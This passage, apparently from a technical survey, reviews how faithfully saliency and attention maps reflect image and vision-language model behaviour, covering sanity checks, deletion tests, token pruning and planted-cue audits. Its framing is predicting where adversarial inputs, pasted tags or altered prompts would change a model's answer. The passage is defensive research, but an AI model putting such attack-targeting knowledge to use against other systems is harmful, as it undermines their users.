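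The order of randomisation is another problem. When only the top layers are random, the lower ones work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of sky, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the sky dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay dominant. If some activations are ten times as strong as an equal number of others, and the strong ones together push the next neuron up, the formula that Binder and colleagues derived implies that the weak ones outweigh them in only about 3 per cent of random draws of the weights.

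In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely affect the output. Binder and colleagues found this in ResNet-34, where the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. If the model has changed only a little, a saliency map that changed completely would misrepresent it.

A result in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) fits this criticism. When only the last layer was randomised, the rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.30 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for leave-one-out, which works like occlusion. By this test, leave-one-out is less sensitive to the weights than the gradient, although it measures the model's behaviour directly.

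Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises from the bottom layer upwards. Averaging out the noise in the maps made the gradient-based methods look worse and left guided backpropagation almost unaffected. The other version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the entropy of the map's values rises, instead of comparing maps with SSIM. It ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the original result.

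The repaired tests also have faults. A map of random values should always score lowest, but in the entropy version, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly lower than the random map in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also rated how consistently each test behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74.

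Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that a map should change when the model's behaviour does, but they would use the weight test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues examined pass that check, including guided backpropagation. The strongest claim of 2018, that some popular maps are independent of the model, therefore does not hold in general. The warning about judging maps by eye still holds, because an untrained network can produce a convincing outline.

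### Why a pass says little about weak points

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes sensitivity to a model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. This sensitivity is also necessary for predicting attacks, because the vulnerability map $V$ depends on the model. A saliency map that stays the same for every set of weights can't distinguish one model's weak points from another's. At best it could mark places where most models are weak, and if those places were edges, an edge detector would mark them just as well.

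A method can pass both the weight test and the label test even if its maps have nothing to do with where an attack would succeed. For example, a program could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and fill the map with the resulting noise. Any change to the weights would produce an entirely different map, so the method would pass the weight test with an excellent score. It would also pass the label test, because a network trained on shuffled labels has different weights.

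Neither test measures how the output responds to changes in the image, because neither changes the image. Both compare a working model with a useless one, but an attacker faces only the working model.

### Can different attention give the same answer?

The debate about attention began with text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested models with a single attention layer. In these models, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, identifying diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage.

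"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, depending on the dataset and class. Agreement with leave-one-out scores was similarly weak.

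The correlation was much higher, at 0.50 to 0.79, when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients pass only through the values. When each word is processed separately, its influence is roughly proportional to its attention, as in the single-layer formulas, but a BiLSTM mixes information from the surrounding words into each position.

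For the other test, they kept the trained model and its word vectors but changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while giving nearly the same output. For one scathing film review, shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The original attention for this review was concentrated on the word "waste", while an alternative set of weights emphasised "was". The model's output was 0.01, firmly negative, with both sets. Across the datasets, they very often found such alternatives.

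One reason is that if the vectors at all positions contain much the same information, any set of weights that adds up to 1 gives almost the same average.

Serrano and Smith (2019) zeroed attention weights instead of rearranging them. According to Chaszczewicz, they found it easier to flip a model's decision by removing the words with the highest gradient importance than by removing those with the most attention.

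### The reply, and what "explanation" means

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. The search therefore had far more freedom than the model does. An average IMDb film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

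"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the models needed attention, by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. The paper dropped both datasets on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered there.

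Next they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without any adversary. Attention was fairly stable for short sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative attention patterns that Jain and Wallace found in the diabetes data less remarkable.

Finally, they trained a complete adversarial model to give nearly the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. It found alternatives, but less extreme ones than a separate search for each text had produced. To see whether these were as informative as the original weights, they gave both to a simple network that processes each word on its own. The F1 scores were:

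| Attention weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than any others on three of the four datasets, and tied with the adversarial weights on the anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention contains information about which words are important.

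Jain and Wallace want an explanation to identify which words are responsible for the output, and they consider it misleading if a very different one would fit equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat attention as one of several possible explanations and ask whether it is meaningful. Attention can fail the first, stricter standard and still meet the second, so most of the two papers' results are compatible.

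An attacker faces the model with the attention weights it actually computes, so for predicting attacks it does not matter that other weights would have given the same answer. With the original weights, a small change to the vector for "waste" still moves the average more than an equal change to the vector for "was". The simple network in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test shows that the highlighted words are informative about the correct label, but the original model may not be sensitive to the same words, so the test does not establish that attention finds weak points.

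Attention's weak correlation with leave-one-out scores is more relevant evidence, because those scores measure how the output changes when the input changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter called this part of Jain and Wallace's work convincing. According to Chaszczewicz, Neely and colleagues (2021) later objected that agreement is a poor test because many attribution methods correlate weakly with one another. But Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with the BiLSTM's attention.

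### Interventions in models that process images

Vision transformers have the same mixing problem as the BiLSTM, repeated at every layer. For this reason, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider attention maps only partial clues to a classifier's decision. They built a classifier in which image patches never exchange information through attention, so its score for a class is a sum of separate contributions that can be mapped back onto the image. The resulting map is exact, but the classifier loses some accuracy, and ordinary VLMs do not work this way.

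Kang and colleagues ran the closest VLM counterpart to shuffling attention. When they moved attention away from sinks in all heads, the model could not answer. Later layers in a deep network depend on the attention of earlier ones, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention weights can't be separated from the rest of the model.

In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) intervened on hidden states instead. For yes-or-no questions about images, they removed the visual contribution to the residual stream at one layer, scaled the edit to a fixed size, ran the remaining layers and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They repeated this at successive layers in six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families.

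The edit had large effects in earlier layers and little effect in later ones. Zhou and colleagues call the layer where the effect becomes weak the evidence anchoring boundary. They define it as the first layer after the peak where the effect's three-layer average and its 75th percentile over all remaining layers are both below a tenth of the peak. The boundary was at layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 18 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B and layer 40 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They set each boundary using 48 questions and tested it on 72 others, where the effect was 14 to 26 times larger before the boundary than after it.

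A large ratio is partly a result of the boundary's definition, but it held for new questions, which shows that the pattern is stable. A gradual decline would also satisfy the definition, so the boundary need not be a sudden switch. The boundary also applies only to this kind of edit, and other interventions might lose their effect at a different depth.

Zhou and colleagues decoded an answer from each layer's hidden state and found that these intermediate answers could keep becoming more reliable after the boundary. The effect therefore did not fade simply because the model had already reached an answer. Perhaps the model had by then copied the information it needed from the visual tokens into the text tokens and continued processing it there.

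Attention does not necessarily fade at the same depth. In one example, when asked about a bowl, LLaVA-1.5-7B still attended to the area around it at layer 24, twice as deep as its boundary, and InternVL3.5-8B did so at layer 30. Zhou and colleagues give only this example and do not estimate how common the pattern is. The comparison is also indirect, because the loss of effect was measured across many questions, while the attention map comes from one image and averages over all heads.

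If the pattern is common, it matters a great deal which layer an attacker or defender takes an attention map from. A late map could highlight the bowl at a depth where editing the visual information no longer changes much. The bowl would be no safer, because altering its pixels also affects all the early layers, where visual information has a strong influence. Maps from before the boundary might therefore predict attacks better than maps from after it, but Zhou and colleagues did not attack their models, so this remains untested.

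## Tests that hide parts of the input

Randomising a model's weights tests only whether a map depends on the model. To test whether the map marks the parts of the image that the answer depends on, researchers keep the model fixed and hide parts of the input. They can use the resulting changes in the output to make a new map, which is called perturbation-based attribution, or to test a map made from attention or gradients.

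### Occlusion, RISE and Shapley values

Occlusion hides one region at a time. On an 8×8 grid it takes 65 forward passes, one for the intact image and one for each cell.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, hides many regions at once. It generates thousands of random masks, each of which leaves some regions visible and blacks out the rest, and runs the model on every masked image. A region's score is the average output over the masks that left it visible:

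$$R_j = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_n)\,m_{n,j}$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, such as the probability of "red", $m_{n,j}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves region $j$ visible and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the probability that a mask leaves a region visible. According to *AnswerMap*, one RISE map takes 4,000 to 8,000 passes.

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the $n$ parts of the input. The Shapley value of part $j$ is its average effect when it joins a set $S$ of other parts, over all possible sets:

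$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Calculating the values exactly for $n$ parts takes $2^n$ passes. For 36 parts that is about 69 billion, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of sets.

These methods can give the same region very different scores. Suppose the model's confidence in "red" is always either 0 or 1 and depends only on the front and rear halves of the bus. The front half then gets these scores:

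| Method | Either half is enough | Both halves are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the front half (occlusion) | 0 | 1 |
| Show the front half alone | 1 | 0 |
| RISE with $p = 0.5$, minus the score of an irrelevant region | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction between the halves | −1 | 1 |

Unlike occlusion, RISE and Shapley values find the front half in both cases, but they don't show which case it is. The interaction in the last row does. It equals the output with both halves visible, minus the two outputs with only one half visible, plus the output with neither visible. An attacker who wants to cover up evidence needs to know which case applies, because covering one half is enough only if the model needs both.

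### Errors that hiding introduces

Hiding a region means filling it with something else, usually grey, black, a blur or the average colour of the dataset. Few training photographs contain grey squares, so the output may change because the image looks strange rather than because the model has lost evidence.

*AnswerMap* found that hiding part of an image can change answers that stay the same when the whole image is removed. It looked at questions about text in images that the model answered correctly both with and without the image. Greying out the 12.5 per cent of the image that its map ranked highest changed 22 per cent of these answers, while greying out random regions changed 2.4 per cent. Perhaps the model misreads a half-covered word but guesses well when it sees no word at all.

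The choice of fill also matters. Blurring a red bus hides its shape but leaves its colour, so a blur would make the bus look unimportant for the question "What colour is the bus?" In *AnswerMap*, however, switching from grey to blur changed the results for questions about text by at most 1.3 percentage points, probably because both make text unreadable.

Another way to avoid strange images is to hide information inside the model. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) stops chosen attention heads from attending to the image and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls on a four-way question about what the image shows. It then subtracts the fall for an unrelated photograph, which should cancel any general disruption. That second fall was close to zero, so comparisons with other sets of heads were more informative. The net fall was 0.125 for the chosen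 heads and between −0.001 and 0.025 for sink heads, whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. Blocking many heads is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers, deals with strange images by making them normal:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
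3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

The new model was trained on images with such holes, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. By this test, several popular methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, were no better than random at finding informative pixels.

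However, ROAR tests the new model. If the original model used only the front of the bus, a faithful map marks the front, but the new model can learn to use the rear and remain accurate. The holes can also reveal the answer, because a map that traces the bus exactly leaves a bus-shaped hole that the new model can learn to recognise. ROAR also requires a full training run for each method at each amount of removal, which is impractical for a large VLM.

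For predicting attacks, strangeness is less of a problem, because an attacker can exploit it too.

### The AnswerMap experiment

*AnswerMap* proposes a new map and tests it against older ones. The researchers ask the model a yes-or-no question about each of eight horizontal and eight vertical strips of the image. The score for each cell, where two strips cross, is the product of their probabilities of "yes".

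This takes 16 passes. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on one A100 GPU, a map took 0.41 seconds, compared with 1.80 for occlusion and 0.07 for attention. The method needs only output probabilities, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol. Its weakness is that it never tests cells individually, so if there is one bus at the top left and another at the bottom right, the map also highlights the top right and bottom left.

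For the deletion test, the researchers used 400 questions from TextVQA, which is about text in images, and 800 from GQA, which is about objects and their relations. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly, reduced every map to an 8×8 grid, painted the eight highest-ranked cells grey and asked again. As a control, they painted eight random cells grey. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed:

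| Map | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Gradient relevancy | 36.8 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| Token activation | 33.2 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Attention, picked layer | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

Gradient relevancy, a method by Chefer and colleagues, weights attention by its gradients. Token activation maps measure how strongly each visual token's internal state points to the word the model generated.

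On TextVQA, hiding the cells chosen by single-layer attention did more than twice as much damage as hiding random cells. On GQA, attention scored 1.5 percentage points lower than random, but that is at most 12 of the 800 answers, too few to show that attention is worse than chance. Gradient relevancy clearly beat random on both benchmarks, which fits the earlier argument that gradients include routes to the output that attention weights leave out.

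The researchers were testing their own method, and some of their choices may have put attention at a disadvantage. They picked the attention layer by how well its map agreed with the model's own pointing, rather than by how much damage the deletions did. They also left in the attention sinks, which they blame for the poor results. A version that selected individual heads did no better than choosing cells at random, but it skipped the calibration step that Kang and colleagues use to find the heads that locate objects. The experiment is strong evidence against raw attention maps but weaker evidence against carefully filtered ones.

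For three larger models, the researchers compared only AnswerMap, occlusion and random cells on TextVQA. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion shrank from 4.6 points to less than one, so its main advantage on those models is speed. The deletion results for attention come only from the smallest model, and attention may do better on others, as it did in the pointing test.

The deletion test can also be seen as a crude untargeted attack that covers an eighth of the image. Covering areas at random changed 8.2 per cent of correct TextVQA answers, while using gradient relevancy to choose the areas changed 36.8 per cent. But many of these changes probably came from covering the text that the question was about, and failing to read hidden text is not evidence of a weakness in the model. The test does not show where a misleading sign would do the most harm.

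*AnswerMap* also reports results on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the image. The model said "yes" 4,006 times and was wrong 223 of those times. The highest value in the map separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.833, where 0.5 is chance. Greying out random cells reversed 11.2 per cent of the wrong answers but only 1.4 per cent of the right ones.

### Results that favour attention

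*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports a very different result. Its model scored 83.8 per cent on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. Masking random regions lowered the score to 77.7 per cent, while masking the same number of regions, chosen because they received the most attention, lowered it to 36.5 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

Zhu and colleagues added a small module, the visual grounder, to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and the map shows this module's attention rather than ordinary attention. Whenever the model writes down something to check in the image, the grounder attends to the image and inserts 32 vectors into the model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the grounder for matching a map from a separate vision-language model, but only when the final answer was correct.

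Training probably explains part of the gap between the two experiments, because the grounder exists only to extract visual evidence and its reward discouraged attention to irrelevant background. The benchmark may matter as much. A typical V* question concerns one or two small objects, so covering the right spot removes nearly all the evidence. When a GQA question is about a large object, covering one spot may leave plenty of evidence visible.

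Repeating the masking test on a grounder trained without the reward for matching could separate these explanations. Zhu and colleagues trained such a grounder, which scored 82.6 per cent on V*, but they report masking results only for the full version, not for this one or for the attention of the original Qwen3-VL. Grounding training can't be the whole explanation, since Mann and colleagues found that ordinary VLMs also lose accuracy when the most-attended image patches are masked.

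Attention may also do well on charts. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) average the language model's attention over all heads and layers and project it back onto the image. They conclude from a deletion test that the resulting maps are faithful to the model's behaviour. A chart concentrates its information in a few bars, lines and labels, and much of the rest is blank. Any map that avoids the blank areas has an advantage over random deletion, so success on charts may not carry over to street scenes.

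The type of question can change the ranking of methods even within one model. Wahba and colleagues replaced up to 90 per cent of an image with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, raw attention came second of seven methods on questions about photographs, scoring 0.80 against 0.92 for their own method. A gradient relevancy method came last with 0.65, the reverse of the order in *AnswerMap*. When the task was to name the main object in a photograph, raw attention tied for last with 0.18, against 1.03 for the best method. The comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't show which methods beat chance.

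*AnswerMap* reports that the 2026 study by Xurui Song and colleagues, which found many attended regions unnecessary, also found that how faithful attention is varies from one input to the next. If so, the conflicting results may each be correct for the mix of questions tested, and an average deletion score gives little assurance about any particular image. An attacker or defender who relies on an attention map would need to know whether it is faithful for the image at hand.

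### Pruning visual tokens

Visual tokens make up most of a VLM's input, so engineers discard many of them to save a lot of computation. This pruning is in effect a large-scale deletion test. Some pruning methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention. If attention identifies the evidence the model uses, these methods should preserve more accuracy than random pruning.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, found that whether pruning methods beat random pruning depends on the layer. They discarded 90 per cent of visual tokens at a single layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using several methods based on attention and others that keep tokens as different from one another as possible. From about layer 16 of 32, none was more accurate than random pruning. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random pruning became competitive after layer 21 on a general benchmark and after layer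 24 on TextVQA.

To find out why, they measured how much information each token holds at each layer. With all the other visual tokens removed, they compared the probability of the correct answer with and without that token, and took the difference as its information. In the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, most pruning methods kept more information than random pruning, although the attention-based ones kept less than those that aim to keep a variety of tokens. Their advantage over random pruning shrank after layer 10, and by layer 14 random pruning kept the most information.

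The model makes little use of visual tokens in its later layers. Wu and colleagues could remove all of them at layer 16 with almost no effect on the general benchmark, and at layer 24 with almost no effect on TextVQA. This roughly agrees with the boundary that Zhou and colleagues found at layer 12 of the same model, and is another reason to expect little from late attention maps.

Wu and colleagues also report that accuracy improved when they removed the 75 per cent of tokens with the least information. On TextVQA, doing so at layer 10 raised the score by 6.1 per cent. But their measure uses the correct answer and therefore selects tokens that favour it, so the improvement does not prove that the discarded tokens were generally harmful. The measure also scores one token at a time, so it misses evidence that several tokens provide only together, such as the letters of a long word.

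Early attention does better than chance, but it does not identify a unique set of important tokens. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 64 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 visual tokens. One used attention inside the vision encoder, and the other selected for variety while taking the question into account. On GQA, the model's accuracy was 55.6 per cent with the attention-based set, 58.7 per cent with the varied set and 61.9 per cent with all 576 tokens. Across four benchmarks, the tokens chosen by both methods made up only 18 to 26 per cent of all the tokens chosen by either. For two random sets of 64, the figure would be about 6 per cent.

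Most of the tokens that attention ranks highest are therefore replaceable, at least after the encoder has mixed information between image patches. Because of this mixing, a pruned token's neighbours may still hold some of its content, so covering the same patches in the photograph could do more damage than pruning their tokens.

Song and colleagues also tested how stable attention is. They changed the colour of the padding around the image, added mild noise or altered the resolution, none of which affects what the image shows. The ranking of tokens by attention shifted markedly. Tokens on meaningful objects kept their attention, while tokens on less informative areas fluctuated and sometimes ranked high. Song and colleagues measured this stability by dividing the standard deviation of each token's attention across the altered images by its mean. Removing the tokens with the most stable attention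 did more harm than removing those with the least stable attention.

Averaging maps over several slightly altered copies of an image might therefore show which regions the model depends on better than a single map does. It might also make predictions of vulnerability more reliable, since a region that ranks high with only one padding colour is a poor basis for deciding where to attack or defend. However, Song and colleagues tested only pruning, not attacks.

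### The part of the input that an image map leaves out

All these tests hide parts of the image and leave the question intact. If the model can answer from the question alone, hiding the image has no effect, and every map fails the deletion test. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is there a tennis racket?", where deleting the area people marked as the racket barely changed the model's confidence.

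They treat the human marking as a perfect explanation that the test wrongly penalises. But if the model did not need to look at the racket, a map that highlights it is plausible but not faithful, and the test may have been right to penalise it. We can't tell from the deletion result alone whether the model ignored the racket or used it alongside equally good evidence in the text.

Ky and colleagues compared eight methods, plus random maps, on three VLMs. The methods score words as well as image patches, so they ranked the methods once by hiding parts of the image and once by hiding parts of the text. The two rankings were unrelated (Kendall's τ = −0.06).

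They then based a score on the interaction in the bus table, replacing the two halves with the highest-ranked image patches and the highest-ranked words. Computing it takes 62 passes per example when the test removes the input in ten steps. Attention rollout, gradient relevancy and AttnLRP (which traces relevance backwards through the attention layers by fixed rules) scored highest, at 0.099 to 0.102. Token activation maps scored 0.081 and random maps 0.073. The advantage over random maps was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between examples, which had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14.

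This ranking conflicts with *AnswerMap*, in which rollout barely beat random cells and gradient relevancy did far better. This is possibly because a method can earn a high joint score by ranking the words well, and *AnswerMap* did not test word rankings. The joint score can also mislead when the image and the text are each enough for the answer. Their interaction is then negative, as it is for the two interchangeable halves of the bus, so a map that correctly identifies both would score worse than one that finds neither. Ky and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing benchmarks designed to be hard to answer from text alone.

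How much VLMs rely on text is a question in its own right. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, measured it with MM-SHAP, a method they had developed earlier for other kinds of models. It computes a Shapley value for every text token and every image patch. If $\Phi_T$ is the sum of the absolute values for the text and $\Phi_I$ the sum for the image, the text's share is

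$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

For answers of several tokens, they calculate the values for each output token, rescale them so that their absolute values add up to 1, and average the results. They also size the image patches so that there are about as many patches as text tokens, which usually means 36 patches. Otherwise, the modality with more pieces might appear more important only because it has more values to add up.

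Parcalabescu and Frank tested four 7-billion-parameter VLMs released in 2023 or 2024. Text contributed more than the image in every model and on every task, both when the models gave answers and when they explained them. The image's share was larger in the explanations.

A large text share does not mean that a model ignores the image. Without the question "What colour is the bus?", the model would be unlikely to output a colour, so the question has a large effect on the probability of "red". The share also includes the instructions in the prompt, and MM-SHAP counts a token that lowers the probability of the answer as much as one that raises it. Newer models may also have a different balance between text and images.

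In some cases, though, a model does rely on the text instead of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of questions that begin "How many". If "two" is the most common answer in the training data, a model can often be right without using the image. An attention map over the image will still have bright regions, because it shows only how the image's share of the attention is distributed.

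An image map therefore cannot rule out that the most vulnerable part of the input is in the text. An attacker who can change the prompt, or a document that the model reads along with the photograph, may be able to change the answer without changing the image. The vulnerability map $V$ would show this only if it included the words as regions, and any attention or saliency map meant to predict $V$ would have to include them too.

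## Tests with a planted flaw whose place is known

Deletion tests change the image, which can itself disturb the model. Researchers can avoid this by altering the training data so that a model learns to rely on a cue at a known place, or by building images in which only one place holds the answer. They then check whether the map marks that place. Yona and Greenfeld took this approach with paired photographs in which only the espresso determined the label.

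The test is valid only if the model has learned the cue. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) recommends cues that look natural and that a model verifiably learns. These aims conflict because an obvious cue is easy to learn but unlike most accidental flaws.

### A background that gives the answer away

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird placed against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When shown these backgrounds without any animals, the network gave the matching class 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

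The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask that covered everything except the animal. The SSIM score was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, and practically zero for a random map. The other two methods, including VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.08. In a more lenient comparison, the researchers weighted the mask by the same method's map of the background alone. All 15 methods then scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. This second comparison partly measures whether a method agrees with itself, so the first is better evidence that most methods found the background.

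Flaws with no location in the image were harder to see in the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

They also asked 54 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for sale) to 5 (definitely would). With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the background-reliant model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other bugs more firmly, mainly because they saw those models give wrong answers.

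### Auditors who do not suspect the cue

The researchers in that experiment knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when an auditor does not know where to look. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and tied one class to one of three cues: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

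A model counted as reliant if adding the cue moved more than 85 per cent of images from other classes into the cue's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 per cent for every cue. This percentage is also the success rate of an attacker who pastes a tag into an image, so the planted flaw is a vulnerability.

The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. In each pair, the first number is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a normal model.

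| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost as strongly in the normal model, which did not rely on it, so the first numbers alone would be misleading. For dogs, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more in the normal model. Perhaps the tag stands out because of its sharp edges. An auditor who sees a bright tag therefore can't conclude that the model depends on it without a normal model to compare it with, and auditors rarely have one. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

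An auditor who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues used such images to compare the maps of models that rely on the tag with those of normal models. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. They concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. The lower scores are hard to interpret, because noisy gradient maps might differ as much between two normal models. The comparison also covers the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the maps were unusually bright in the empty corner where an attacker would paste the tag.

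The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, after warning some of them about possible spurious cues. For models that relied on spurious cues, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only the model's answers and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The only group that clearly rejected such a model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class.

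An auditor who suspects a cue, such as the hospital tag, knows which images to examine and which class to explain. But the auditor can also paste the tag into some images and see whether the answers change. This test needs no map, and the researchers used it to establish that the model relied on the cue.

### Questions about one object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests saliency maps using questions about images where the location of the evidence is known. The computer-generated scenes contain three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a correct map should highlight only that sphere. The model has no planted flaw, so this tests only whether maps show what the answer depends on.

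The dataset has 10,000 images, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex questions. The model combines a convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question. It answered 98.2 per cent of the single-object questions correctly.

If $R_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ and $G$ is the set of pixels on the target object, the mass accuracy is

$$\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_p R_p}$$

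or the share of the map's total value that falls on the object. Rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and calculates the share of them that lie on it. These are the averages for correctly answered single-object questions:

| Method | Mass, all objects | Mass, large objects | Rank, all objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
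| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. Its success shows that a map can highlight the object a question is about. Grad-CAM did very badly, although it had passed the weight-randomisation test that guided backpropagation failed. Its coarse maps probably explain part of this, since its rank accuracy was much better for large objects.

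These results overstate how well the methods work, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average-coloured baseline image but only 0.27 with a black one. Someone applying the method to an ordinary photograph has no correct map to show which baseline is better.

The benchmark also assumes that the model uses only the target object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on that object, and the best methods' scores hardly changed. But the model may need the other objects to work out which one the question is about, so a saliency map with a perfect score might not be the most faithful one. Arras and colleagues did not test attention maps.

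### Backdoor triggers

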